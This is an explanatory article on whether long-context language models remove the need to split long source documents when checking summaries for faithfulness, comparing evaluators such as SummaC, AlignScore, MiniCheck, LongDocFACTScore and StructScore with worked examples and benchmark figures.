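# Do long-context language models remove the need to split documents when checking summaries for faithfulness?

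## What is a faithfulness check, and why were long documents cut up for it?

A faithfulness check tests whether a source text supports everything in its summary. Faithfulness is often also called factual consistency, and an unsupported statement is called a hallucination. The check matters because language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write summaries that read fluently whether or not the source supports them. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had annotators compare one-sentence summaries of BBC articles with the articles and found hallucinations in more than 70% of the summaries. The summarizers of 2020 are long out of date, but researchers still use the paper's distinctions.

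A person can check a summary against its source by reading both, but this takes hours if the source is a long report. Researchers have therefore built evaluators, which are models or procedures that judge whether a source supports a summary. For years, evaluators had to split long sources into pieces because the models inside them could take in only a few hundred words at once. The leading models of 2026 accept hundreds of thousands of words, so splitting may no longer be necessary.

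### Support from the source and truth about the world

Suppose a city council publishes a long report on the repair of a library. The following six sentences are many pages apart, and nothing else in the report is relevant to the summary.

1. The public library on Alder Street in Lisbon closed on 3 March for repairs to its roof.
2. The council set aside €200,000 for the work.
3. In April engineers found rot in the main beams, and the work stopped for five weeks.
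4. New beams added €90,000 to the bill.
5. During the closure a van lent books in the square outside.
6. The library reopened on 10 September.

A model's summary of the report makes six claims, a claim being a single statement that one can check.

| Claim | Where the evidence lies | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A. The library closed in March for roof repairs. | Sentence 1 | Faithful |
| B. It stayed shut for just over six months. | Sentences 1 and 6 | Faithful |
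| C. Rot is the only cause of delay that the council reports. | The whole report | Faithful |
| D. The council set aside €90,000 for the work. | Sentence 2 contradicts it | Unfaithful |
| E. Lisbon is the capital of Portugal. | Nowhere | Unfaithful |
| F. Visitors complained about the closure. | Nowhere | Unfaithful |

Claim E is true but unfaithful, because it is not in the council's report. Maynez and colleagues would call it a factual hallucination, meaning correct information that the document does not contain. In one of their examples, a summary correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, but the date was not in the article. They also separate errors by origin. Claim D is an intrinsic hallucination, because it takes a figure from the source and attaches it to the wrong thing. Claims E and F are extrinsic, because they bring in material from outside the source.

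Evaluators must choose whether to penalize a true addition. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept one if it improved the summary, and noted that the field had no consensus. Most later work penalizes them. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, class a summary that adds true background as accurate but inconsistent, and count it as a failure. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of evaluators on eleven datasets, applies the same strict rule because people's knowledge and beliefs affect what they consider true, whereas everyone can inspect the source. The rule also has a practical use. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, give the example of a customer who asks whether a subscription includes priority email support. Only the company's current documents can settle that, and what a model learned elsewhere may be out of date. The strict rule would also have penalized few true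 additions in Maynez and colleagues' data, because over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations they found were false.

The strict rule does not specify how firmly the source must support a claim. The council's report never states the length of the closure, but anyone can work out claim B from the two dates. *VeriTrail* (2025) requires at least strong implication, meaning that a careful reader would naturally infer the entire claim without added assumptions or outside information. This standard is weaker than explicit statement but stronger than suggestion. A text that says only that John worked on several team projects, for example, does not support the claim that John highlights the importance of collaboration for innovation.

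### What an evaluator returns, and how researchers grade it

A current evaluator can be as simple as a prompt. With the one printed in *Averaging Bias* (2026), a language model receives a source document and one sentence of a summary, and must output 1 if the sentence is faithful and 0 if it is unfaithful or the case is doubtful. Other evaluators return a score between 0 and 1, which a user turns into a verdict by choosing a threshold. Yu and colleagues' system labels each claim as entailed, contradicted or baseless, and provides the source sentences that justify the first two labels.

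Researchers test an evaluator by running it on summaries that people have already judged and measuring how closely its judgments agree with theirs. Three measures of agreement are common.

- **Balanced accuracy** is the mean of the evaluator's accuracy on faithful items and its accuracy on unfaithful items, so that guessing gives 50%.
- **The area under the ROC curve** (ROC AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen faithful summary scores higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one, and guessing again gives 50%.
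- **Kendall's tau** takes all pairs of summaries and subtracts the share that the evaluator and the human judges rank in opposite orders from the share that they rank in the same order, which gives a number between −1 and 1.

Plain accuracy would be misleading because the datasets are unbalanced. In the six that Laban and colleagues collected, the share of faithful summaries ranges from 6.6% to 90.6%. On the dataset with the highest share, an evaluator that labeled every summary faithful would have about 90% accuracy but only 50% balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy depends on the threshold the user sets, so *BUMP* (2022), a benchmark of summaries with a single planted error, uses ROC AUC, which covers all thresholds. Kendall's tau suits graded human judgments, such as the share of a summary's sentences that the source supports. In *LongDocFACTScore*, Bishop, Xie and Ananiadou (2023) preferred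 it to the better-known Spearman correlation because it is more robust in small samples. They had two samples, 45 summaries of medical articles and 45 of physical science articles.

### Tokens, context windows and what truncation loses

Language models process text in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that one token is about four characters of English, or three-quarters of a word. The ratio differs between models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a million tokens is about 750,000 words on the company's older models and about 555,000 on its newer ones.

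The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model can take in at once. The source, the summary and the instructions all have to fit, and often the model's answer as well. For years most evaluators used entailment models, which predict whether one text follows from another. Most of those were versions of BERT, a small language model from 2018 with a window of 512 tokens, or about 380 words. Liu, Halder and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection*, attribute the difficulty of handling longer texts to attention, the step in which the model relates every token to every other. For *n* tokens this takes *n*² comparisons, so a text ten times as long needs a hundred times as many comparisons.

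The book chapters that Liu and colleagues worked with average 5,101 tokens, and the summaries average 505. An average summary alone would nearly fill BERT's window, leaving almost no room for the chapter.

Truncation, the crude way to make a long source fit, keeps the beginning and drops the rest. Bishop and colleagues report that truncating evaluators discarded, on average, over half the tokens of a long document. This can cause errors in both directions. If the council's report is cut off after sentence 3, the reopening date disappears, and claim B looks unsupported although it is faithful. Claim C would look supported even if, on a later page, the council had blamed a strike. Cutting the source into pieces and judging a claim against each of them at least takes every sentence into account.

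The small window was only one reason to split documents. Researchers had trained entailment models mostly on pairs of single sentences, and Laban and colleagues found in pilot experiments that the models failed on documents of 50 sentences or more. The models could also fail on short documents. In the paper's opening example, the model received a whole four-sentence document and a three-sentence summary whose last sentence had no support. It put the probability that the document supported the summary at 0.91. When Laban and colleagues paired that last sentence with each document sentence in turn, the highest probability was 0.04. The whole document fitted easily in the window, so the improvement came from giving the model inputs like those it was trained on.

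For years, the standard benchmarks gave researchers little reason to worry about length. Zhong and Litman (2025) observe in *Discourse-Driven Evaluation* that these benchmarks contained only documents of under 1,000 words. Articles in the two news collections they tabulate average 361 and 519 words, while the scientific papers in their longest set average 6,236.

The limit on size has since almost disappeared. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with up to 922,000 for input, and Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a million for each of the company's four current models, including the cheapest. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) tests language models on 67 books, nearly all recent novels, that average 98,587 words. The longest has 257,445 words and would fit twice in a window of a million tokens.

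### Cutting the source and splitting the summary

Discussions of evaluators often don't distinguish between splitting the source and splitting the summary. Segmentation means cutting the source into pieces and judging a claim against each piece. For example, an evaluator might receive sentences 1 and 2 of the council's report, then 3 and 4, then 5 and 6. The table of claims A to F came from splitting the summary, while the council's report stayed whole.

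Splitting the document is easily confused with splitting the summary because many evaluators do both. Laban and colleagues split the document and summary into sentences in one step and compare every document sentence with every summary sentence. In Yu and colleagues' method, a model breaks the answer into claims without seeing the source, and a separate step divides the source into overlapping groups of sentences. But an evaluator can do either alone. The prompt in *Averaging Bias* includes the full document and a single summary sentence, and Karpinska and colleagues gave their models an entire novel with a single claim.

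A source of 5,000 tokens had to be split to fit BERT's context window, but a 2026 model can read it whole. People split summaries mainly to find out which statement is wrong, and that reason does not depend on the size of the window.

### Where the evidence for a claim lies

How much harm segmentation can do depends on the claim. If the evidence lies in one passage, as for claim A, some piece of the source will very likely contain all of it. Other claims need evidence from several passages. Claim B, for example, needs the closing date and the reopening date, which are many pages apart. Some claims depend on the whole document. To accept claim C, an evaluator has to find the rot and also make sure that no other page gives another cause of delay. For claims like E and F, there is no evidence anywhere in the document.

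Annotators working with Karpinska and colleagues examined 121 pairs of claims about eight books and judged how much text was needed to check each pair. One or two sentences were enough for 12.4% of the pairs, a longer continuous passage was enough for another 39.7%, and the remaining 47.9% required reasoning over the full book. By this count, about half the claims have their evidence in one passage. These figures may not hold for other material, because the sample is small and the claims were written by readers of fiction about those books. The last group also includes both claims that need a few scattered passages and claims that need the whole book.

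Yu and colleagues give a small example of scattered evidence. A company's terms say in one sentence that only the free trial qualifies for an extension, in another that only new users with verified identities are eligible, and in a third that eligible users may ask for one extension of seven days. An answer states that verified new users can get a one-time seven-day extension of the free trial. The evaluator looks at two sentences at a time, and because no pair contains all three, it labels the claim "not in context" every time. Given the full text, it finds the claim entailed. Yu and colleagues conclude that when every piece gets this label, no piece is sufficient alone, but the document as a whole may still support the claim.

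An evaluator can therefore show that a source supports a claim by producing the passages that do so, but can show that it doesn't only by searching the whole source and finding nothing. A source *D* supports a claim *c* if some set of passages *E* within *D* jointly implies *c*, and *c* is unsupported only if no such set exists. A source of *k* pieces has 2<sup>*k*</sup> − 1 possible sets. The six sentences about the library form 63 sets, and an evaluator that judges the sentences one by one examines only six of them. Contradictions are easier to catch because a single passage usually reveals them, as sentence 2 does for claim D, although the surrounding text can occasionally resolve an apparent conflict.

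Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, make the related point that "not enough information" describes a claim relative to the evidence provided, so the right label may change when the evidence does. They also show how easily a model can mistake an on-topic passage for proof. They trained copies of one small model on different kinds of insufficient evidence and tested them on 54 scientific claims, each paired with evidence that human annotators had confirmed was related but insufficient. A copy trained on unrelated passages labeled the evidence insufficient in 21.6% of cases and the claim supported in 57.4%. A copy trained on near misses labeled the evidence insufficient in 69.1% of cases, but still labeled the claim supported in 14.2%. A larger instruction-following model handled such cases well without special training, so the weakness may be mainly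 limited to small models like those used in the older evaluators. It was a real hazard for those evaluators because a long document cut into pieces contains many passages that are on topic but don't prove the claim.

Human labels can be incomplete in the same way. For each summary sentence, the annotators who judged summaries for Bishop and colleagues saw only the two source snippets that a similarity measure had ranked highest. Their label "not entailed" strictly means that those two snippets do not entail the sentence. For a second dataset in the same study, other researchers had asked annotators to consider the entire article.

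### The question that larger windows raise

With context windows of a million tokens, the simplest approach is to stop splitting documents. *Long context*, Google Cloud's guide for users of its Gemini models, recommends "just putting all of the tokens into the context window" by default. For a faithfulness check, this would mean whole-text evaluation, with the full source and the summary in one prompt.

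Zhong and Litman propose splitting documents along their discourse structure, meaning the way sentences and passages build on one another. In their limitations section, they concede that future models with larger context windows "may no longer require input pre-processing". But they argue that splitting by discourse structure will remain useful because it should make error detection more precise and lets people trace a verdict back to identifiable relations in the text. They add that current models still have trouble using long inputs well.

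The concession and the argument could both be right, because the concession is about whether a document fits, while the argument is about accuracy and being able to inspect a verdict. Zhong and Litman also allow that the benefit might arrive "implicitly", if developers supplied the discourse analysis in the prompt or through further training. The document's structure would then still matter, but nobody would have to cut it.

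## How does an evaluator reach a verdict from pieces of a document?

An evaluator that works on pieces first either splits the whole source or selects a few passages from it. A model then scores each claim against each piece. Finally, a fixed rule combines the scores into one, a step called aggregation. The main designs date from 2021 to 2024 and remain in use.

### SummaC: every pair of sentences

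SummaC, a method by Laban and colleagues, compares every source sentence with every summary sentence. For each pair, an entailment model gives the probabilities that the source sentence entails the summary sentence, that it contradicts it, and that it does neither. The simpler version of SummaC uses only the entailment probability, which gives twelve numbers for the paper's opening example, described earlier.

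| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| **Highest score** | **0.98** | **0.99** | **0.04** |

SummaC first takes the highest score in each column, which belongs to the source sentence that best supports that column's summary sentence. It then averages the three highest scores, which gives 0.67. Without the unsupported third sentence, the summary would score 0.985. The bottom row shows the user which sentence lowered the score.

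A document can be split into pieces as short as single sentences, but Laban and colleagues point out that a summarizer may fuse two source sentences into one, and then neither source sentence alone entails the result.

### AlignScore and MiniCheck: longer pieces

AlignScore, from 2023, cuts the source into pieces of about 350 tokens, counting each word between spaces as a token. According to Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024), in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, it then splits the summary into sentences, scores each sentence against every piece, keeps the highest score per sentence and averages those scores. SummaC aggregates scores in the same way, but AlignScore differs in the size of its pieces and in its scoring model, which its developers trained on 4.7 million examples from seven language tasks, including question answering and paraphrase detection.

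No aggregation rule can make up for bad scores, and Wang and colleagues found some from AlignScore. One source passage gave the height of the Blue Ridge Mountains as about 2,000 feet. AlignScore gave a claim 0.98 when the height was written as "2,000 ft" but 0.02 when it was written as "2000 ft". It also gave 0.97 to a claim that misspelled the name of Napoleon's wife, Marie Louise, as "Mari Louze".

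Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, kept the same scheme with pieces of 400 to 500 tokens. MiniCheck calls a summary sentence supported if its highest score across the pieces exceeds 0.5. The main novelty was the training data. Earlier small models often failed to check every part of a claim or to combine evidence from several sentences. Tang and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 write pairs of sentences that support a fact only together, and then a document containing both. They removed one of the two sentences from the document to create an unsupported example. Across ten datasets, the best MiniCheck model averaged 74.7% balanced accuracy, compared with 70.4% for AlignScore and 75.3% for GPT-4, which cost over 400 times as much to run as MiniCheck.

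MiniCheck can combine sentences in this way only if they are in the same piece. Tang and colleagues say they assume that a single document is enough to validate each supported claim, and that their benchmark does not require reasoning over widely separated evidence. Its documents are also short compared with reports and novels. Even in the dataset with the longest documents, they average under 1,900 words, or about four pieces.

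A later MiniCheck model with seven billion parameters uses pieces of about 32,000 tokens, according to *VeriTrail*. Most reports fit in one piece of that size, so the method splits only the longest sources and evaluates the rest whole.

### LongDocFACTScore: selected passages

Scoring every piece against every claim takes one model call per pair. In *WiCE*, Kamoi and colleagues (2023) used this approach with small entailment models and named it the "MAX" strategy. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 only on evidence selected in advance, because calling a large model for every pair would have been too expensive.

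Retrieval reduces the number of calls by scoring only the passages most similar to the claim. LongDocFACTScore, by Bishop and colleagues, works as follows.

1. Split the source and the summary into sentences. A small model converts each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. For each summary sentence, find the three source sentences whose embeddings are most similar to its own.
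3. Join each of the three to the sentence before it and the sentence after it, which gives three short snippets.
4. Score the summary sentence against each snippet and keep the highest score.
5. Average these scores over all the sentences of the summary.

As a formula, for a summary of *J* sentences *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>*J*</sub>:

score = (1/*J*) × Σ<sub>*j* = 1 to *J*</sub> max<sub>*k* = 1, 2, 3</sub> *m*(*s*<sub>*j*</sub>, *p*<sub>*j*,*k*</sub>)

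Here *p*<sub>*j*,*k*</sub> is the *k*-th snippet retrieved for sentence *s*<sub>*j*</sub>, and *m* is any model that scores a sentence against a snippet. Bishop and colleagues used BARTScore, which measures the probability that the language model BART assigns to the summary sentence given the snippet. The medical articles in their data average 124 sentences and the summaries nine. At those lengths, scoring every article sentence against every summary sentence would take 1,116 calls, while LongDocFACTScore needs 27.

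Retrieval is risky because a passage it misses cannot affect the verdict. A passage can also be very similar to a claim without being evidence for or against it. Schuster, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters*, give the example of a sentence announcing that the text will later discuss whether the claim holds. They therefore select passages with the entailment model itself, keeping those it rates as clearly supporting or contradicting the claim.

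| Method | Pieces | Rule over pieces | Rule over the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC (simpler version) | Every source sentence | Maximum | Mean |
| AlignScore | Every stretch of about 350 tokens | Maximum | Mean |
| MiniCheck | Every stretch of 400 to 500 tokens | Maximum | None: one verdict per sentence |
| LongDocFACTScore | Three retrieved sentences with their neighbours | Maximum | Mean |

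Researchers can freely combine stages from different methods. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) ran SummaC, AlignScore, MiniCheck and other scorers within LongDocFACTScore's scheme, which retrieves snippets and takes the maximum score.

### Why the maximum?

The four methods use the same rule to combine results from the pieces but differ in almost everything else. The council's report on the library shows why they share it. The table gives invented but plausible entailment scores for three claims from that earlier example. Claim A, that the library closed in March for roof repairs, and claim B, that it stayed shut for just over six months, are faithful. Claim D, that the council set aside €90,000, is not.

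| Source sentence | Claim A | Claim B | Claim D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Closed on 3 March for roof repairs | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 2. Council set aside €200,000 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3. Rot stopped the work for five weeks | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 4. New beams added €90,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| 5. A van lent books | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 6. Reopened on 10 September | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
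| **Maximum** | **0.97** | **0.12** | **0.30** |
| **Mean** | **0.18** | **0.05** | **0.06** |
| **Minimum** | **0.01** | **0.01** | **0.01** |

Sentence 1 is enough to establish claim A, and the maximum reflects that. The minimum would be high only if every sentence in the report supported the claim, including the one about the van. Irrelevant sentences also lower the mean, and the effect grows as the source gets longer. If one piece scores 0.97 and 99 irrelevant pieces each score 0.01, the mean is 0.02, while the maximum is still 0.97.

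Tests on human-labeled summaries mostly support this. Laban and colleagues tried all three rules over the sentences of news articles, then averaged over the summary. Balanced accuracy was 72.1% with the maximum, 62.8% with the mean and 55.7% with the minimum. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, repeated the comparison on eight datasets with longer sources, using sections or separate articles as pieces. With MiniCheck as the scorer, the averages were 63.3% for the maximum, 58.1% for the mean and 56.5% for the minimum. These figures understate the difference, because each source in three of the datasets was a single piece, so the rule made no difference there. On the other five, the averages work out at 62.5%, 54.1% and 51.7%, so the minimum was barely better than guessing.

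Wan and colleagues found the same order with GPT-4o as the scorer, but not with Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller general-purpose model, where the maximum gave 55.0% and the mean 58.7%. A likely reason is that the small model accepts claims too readily. Wrongly accepting a claim on the basis of one piece is enough to raise the maximum, but has less effect on the mean.

Contradictions need different treatment, because one contradicting passage should count against a claim however well another passage seems to support it. Schuster and colleagues warn that mistaking a neutral passage for support can hide a real contradiction elsewhere. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) addresses this with a system called HallDetect. For each claim, HallDetect takes the highest probability of entailment from any piece and subtracts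 the highest probability of contradiction from any piece. Claim D's highest entailment probability is 0.30, from sentence 4. If its highest contradiction probability is 0.95, from sentence 2, the result is −0.65. HallDetect flags the entire summary if any claim's result is zero or below.

HallDetect also uses pieces of several sizes. It takes the whole source and its halves, quarters, eighths and sixteenths, which makes at most 31 overlapping pieces. In tests against other methods that run on a single consumer graphics card, it did best on three of four benchmarks. However, the longest sources that Oukelmoun and colleagues describe are news articles of 700 to 800 words. Because the number of pieces is capped, longer documents have longer pieces, and even the smallest pieces of a 100,000-word novel would be over 6,000 words each.

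Claim C is that rot is the only cause of delay the council reports. Taking the minimum score across the pieces would be closer to the right rule for this claim, provided the model scored whether each piece is compatible with it. A single page that mentions a strike would then be enough to reject the claim. None of the four methods in the table works this way, and they would probably accept claim C because of sentence 3, whatever the other pages contained.

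### When the evidence is in two places

The maximum fails on claim B. The claim is faithful, but it depends on two dates and neither is enough alone, so its maximum is only 0.12. Claim D is unfaithful but has a maximum of 0.30, because sentence 4 mentions the right sum, though in a different role. Any threshold low enough to accept B would also accept D.

Pieces of 350 or 500 tokens do not solve this, because the two dates are many pages apart. Retrieval doesn't solve it either. LongDocFACTScore might well find both sentences, but it scores each snippet separately and keeps the better score, so the model never receives the two dates together.

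The obvious remedy is to join the promising passages and score them together. Schuster and colleagues combine the sentences that most strongly support the claim with those that most strongly contradict it, and run the entailment model again. INFUSE, the method Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini (2024) present in *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks*, varies the amount of evidence. It ranks the source sentences by entailment and adds them one at a time until the model's probability that the evidence is neutral towards the claim starts to rise.

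Both methods would probably handle claim B if the six sentences were the whole report, because sentences 6 and 1 have the two highest scores in its column. But a score of 0.12 is close to noise. In a real report of several hundred sentences, dozens of irrelevant ones might score as high by chance and push the two dates down the ranking. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that INFUSE can also stop too early if the next sentence doesn't help but a later one would.

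How often this matters depends on the material. Schuster and colleagues did not see the problem in their applications, where most sentences were self-contained. Mujahid and colleagues found signs of it in court judgments and science fiction stories. They measured how similar each summary sentence was to the whole source, on the theory that broad claims have scattered evidence. Evaluators' scores fell as this similarity rose. In a collection of computer science papers, many evaluators' scores rose with similarity instead, perhaps because several papers repeated the same point. The study had no human labels for these summaries, so it cannot show which low scores were mistakes.

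### How small errors add up

Another weakness of taking the maximum is that false claims are more likely to pass when the source is longer, because each added piece can raise the maximum but never lower it. Suppose that the model wrongly accepts a false claim on 2% of pieces, and that its errors are independent, meaning that a mistake on one piece doesn't change the chance of a mistake on another. With *n* pieces, the probability that the model accepts the claim on at least one of them is 1 − 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>.

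| Pieces | Chance that a false claim passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 3 | 6% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 100 | 87% |

To keep the chance of any error across 100 pieces down to 5%, the model's error rate per piece must be no higher than about 0.05%. Raising the threshold brings the rate closer to that, but it also makes the evaluator reject more true claims.

Real errors are not independent, because a false claim that borrows the source's wording may mislead the model on many pieces, while an outlandish one misleads it on none. If all the mistakes fell on the same few claims, the error rate would stay at 2% however long the document was. Since errors tend to occur together, the rate for 100 pieces is between 2% and the 87% expected if they were independent. Retrieval reduces the number of pieces checked to about three, but these are all on topic, so each is more likely to mislead the model than a piece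 chosen at random.

Laban and colleagues recognized that the maximum is very sensitive to outliers, so their more elaborate version of SummaC instead counts how many of a summary sentence's scores fall into each of 50 equal ranges between 0 and 1. A small trained layer then turns the counts into one score. This raised balanced accuracy from 72.1% to 74.4%, but a user can no longer trace a low score to a particular source sentence.

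Errors also add up across the claims in a summary, but these lead the evaluator to reject faithful summaries. Suppose a summary makes 30 claims, all faithful to the source, and the evaluator accepts each with a probability of 97%. If these errors are independent too, the probability that it accepts all 30 is 0.97<sup>30</sup>, or 40%, so it would reject 60% of faithful summaries of this length. To pass 90% of them, it would have to accept each claim with a probability of 99.65%.

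Most of the methods average scores over the summary, although faithfulness allows no unsupported statement, which would favor using the lowest score. This is partly because the minimum makes the verdict depend on the evaluator's single worst mistake. In Laban and colleagues' test, replacing the mean over summary sentences with the minimum lowered balanced accuracy from 72.1% to 68.8%. In Wan and colleagues' test with MiniCheck, using the minimum made only a small difference, 62.3% against 63.3%.

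The mean of the claim scores can hide an error in a long summary. If 29 claims score 0.98 and one scores 0.02, the mean is 0.95. A list of separate verdicts, such as MiniCheck returns, is better for finding that one claim.

### How well did LongDocFACTScore agree with experts?

To test LongDocFACTScore, Bishop and colleagues had three systems each summarize 15 medical and 15 physical science articles. Three experts per field judged three sentences from each summary. The medical experts were clinicians or in the last years of their training, and the physical science experts had at least a bachelor's degree in the field. Each summary's human score was the share of these sentences that the experts considered supported.

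| Evaluator | Kendall's tau, medical | Kendall's tau, physical science |
|---|---|---|
| LongDocFACTScore | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| BARTScore on the truncated source | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| QuestEval, which generates and answers questions | 0.26 | 0.24 |

A tau of 0.61 means that, leaving ties aside, the evaluator and the experts ranked about 80% of summary pairs in the same order. LongDocFACTScore used BARTScore as its scorer, so the improvement over plain BARTScore came from how it handled the text. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of dividing the source, because plain BARTScore received a truncated article and the entire summary at once, whereas LongDocFACTScore had access to the full article, split the summary, and used short snippets.

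The labels also favored LongDocFACTScore, because Bishop and colleagues chose the two snippets they showed the experts in much the same way that the method chooses its own. If the similarity measure failed to pick out the real evidence, neither the experts nor the evaluator had it. In the second dataset, where annotators considered the entire article, LongDocFACTScore's tau was only 0.29, still the best result but close to the 0.26 for ROUGE-2, a simple count of shared word pairs. The second dataset has only 40 summaries, and they came from different systems, so the labels may not account for the whole drop.

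The gain in speed is easier to establish. On 15 medical samples, LongDocFACTScore took 8 seconds when it scored three source sentences and 134 seconds when it scored all of them. Plain BARTScore took 1 second but left out the end of each article.

Scoring every sentence was slower, and the resulting scores matched the experts' labels slightly less closely. Over both fields combined, tau was 0.610 with three snippets, 0.590 with eleven and 0.575 with all of them. Each extra snippet may bring another chance of a spurious high score, which would explain the gradual decline. The experts' labels could also explain it, because an evaluator that found a sentence's real support outside the experts' two snippets would have disagreed with them.

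## Does it matter where the document is cut?

AlignScore and the original MiniCheck fill each piece with whole sentences up to a fixed size. The cuts don't depend on what the text is about, so one can fall in the middle of an explanation. Zhong and Litman give an example from a US government report on ship safety. The auditors state that they reviewed 12 safety plans, and in the next sentence they begin to explain how they chose them. Fixed-size cutting put these two sentences in different pieces, although they belong to the same paragraph. It also split the conclusion of a chemistry article in two.

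Zhong and Litman's method, StructScore, is meant to prevent this by cutting the source where its argument or story divides. It also adjusts each summary sentence's score according to its position in the summary. The two parts work independently, and Zhong and Litman tested them separately and together.

### A text as a tree

StructScore uses Rhetorical Structure Theory, which William Mann and Sandra Thompson set out in 1988. The theory describes a text as a tree whose leaves are phrases or clauses, called elementary discourse units. Neighbouring units join into larger spans until one span covers the whole text. The parts of each join are linked by a relation, such as elaboration, contrast or condition. Each part is either a nucleus, which carries the main point, or a satellite, which adds to it.

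Here is a plausible tree for three sentences from the council's report on the library. The first sentence has two units, a and b.

```
a–d  (sequence)
├── a–c  nucleus  (elaboration)
│   ├── a–b  nucleus  (sequence)
│   │   ├── a  nucleus    In April engineers found rot in the main beams,
│   │   └── b  nucleus    and the work stopped for five weeks.
│   └── c  satellite      New beams added €90,000 to the bill.
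└── d  nucleus            The library reopened on 10 September.
```

A reader who had only units a, b and d would still follow the story. Unit c adds a detail about the rot, so it is a satellite.

### Cutting at the top of the tree

StructScore uses an existing parser to get the source's tree. A level-1 cut divides the text where the root divides, which here gives a–c and d. A level-2 cut also divides each of those parts, which gives a–b, c and d. In one of Zhong and Litman's examples, the level-1 cut in a 688-unit article comes after unit 648, and a level-2 cut divides the longer part after unit 325.

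Parts of that size are far too long for AlignScore, so StructScore cuts them into fixed-size pieces. The tree therefore determines only one boundary at level 1 and about three at level 2, and the fixed-size splitting determines the rest. If the parser fails, StructScore groups neighbouring sentences by paragraph instead.

In the 688-unit article, the level-1 cut comes 94% of the way through. If the method fills its pieces from the beginning of each part, the cut changes only the last few pieces. Other articles may divide more evenly, but a level-1 cut is a small change.

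### Adjusting the scores of summary sentences

The second part of StructScore uses the tree of the summary. Zhong and Litman studied 3,138 sentences from 293 summaries of government reports and scientific papers, and found that the sentences annotators had marked as containing errors tended to be less central to their summaries. To measure centrality, StructScore gives each unit a depth score, which is highest for units that remain important all the way up to the root. The tree above has four levels. Units a, b and d are nuclei at every level, so each scores 4. Unit c is important only at its own level, two below the root, so it scores 2. StructScore then takes the highest score among a sentence's units and divides it by the depth of the tree to get a number *x* between 0 and 1.

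If an evaluator gave sentence *i* the score *s*<sub>*i*</sub>, StructScore changes it in two steps:

*f*<sub>*i*</sub> = *s*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>1 + (*x̄* − *x*<sub>*i*</sub>)</sup>

*s*<sub>*i*</sub>* = *f*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>1 + α*h*<sub>*i*</sub></sup>

Here *x̄* is the mean of *x* over the summary, and *h*<sub>*i*</sub> is the height of the sentence's part of the tree, which is 0 for a sentence with a single unit. Zhong and Litman set α to 1. Because the scores lie between 0 and 1, an exponent above 1 lowers them and one below 1 raises them.

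Suppose that the three sentences about the library are the summary and that the evaluator gave each of them 0.80.

| Sentence | *x* | After the first step | *h* | After the second step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rot stopped the work | 1.0 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.69 |
| New beams added €90,000 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.74 |
| The library reopened | 1.0 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.83 |

The first step penalizes the minor detail, and the second imposes a larger penalty on the sentence with two units. With a height of 3, that sentence would have ended at 0.48. The second step also has weaker support in the data. Based on Zhong and Litman's figures, about 73% of the sentences with errors had a height of at least 1, compared with 69% of those without errors.

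Re-weighting alone had modest and uneven effects. It raised AlignScore's area under the ROC curve, for which guessing gives 50%, from 77.5% to 81.2% on scientific papers and from 73.5% to 76.6% on legal opinions, but lowered it from 56.5% to 54.0% on meeting transcripts. The penalty for complex sentences produced the whole gain on the scientific papers. These papers come from one of the two collections in which Zhong and Litman had looked for error patterns, so they are not an entirely independent test.

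### Where the new cuts helped and where they hurt

The next table gives the area under the ROC curve for AlignScore and MiniCheck, with their usual pieces and with level-1 cuts, but without re-weighting. MiniCheck scores each summary sentence separately here because it did poorly on whole summaries. The last two columns are for GPT-4o and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, MiniCheck's larger successor.

| Collection (summaries) | Words per source | AlignScore | With level-1 cuts | MiniCheck | With level-1 cuts | GPT-4o | Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B |
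|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNews, joined news articles (90) | 669 | 46.7 | 45.9 | 57.7 | 44.8 | 51.1 | 55.4 |
| QMSum, meeting transcripts (90) | 1,139 | 56.5 | 61.3 | 60.7 | 61.1 | 70.2 | 65.4 |
| GovReport, government reports (147) | 2,008 | 87.0 | 86.7 | 83.2 | 87.5 | 86.8 | 82.8 |
| LegalSumm, Canadian legal opinions (50) | 2,874 | 73.5 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 69.0 | 67.7 | 55.8 |
| arXiv, scientific papers (146) | 4,407 | 77.5 | 79.5 | 78.7 | 85.2 | 67.8 | 75.1 |
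| ChemSumm, chemistry articles (90) | 4,612 | 61.0 | 64.2 | 59.7 | 63.6 | 61.5 | 63.4 |

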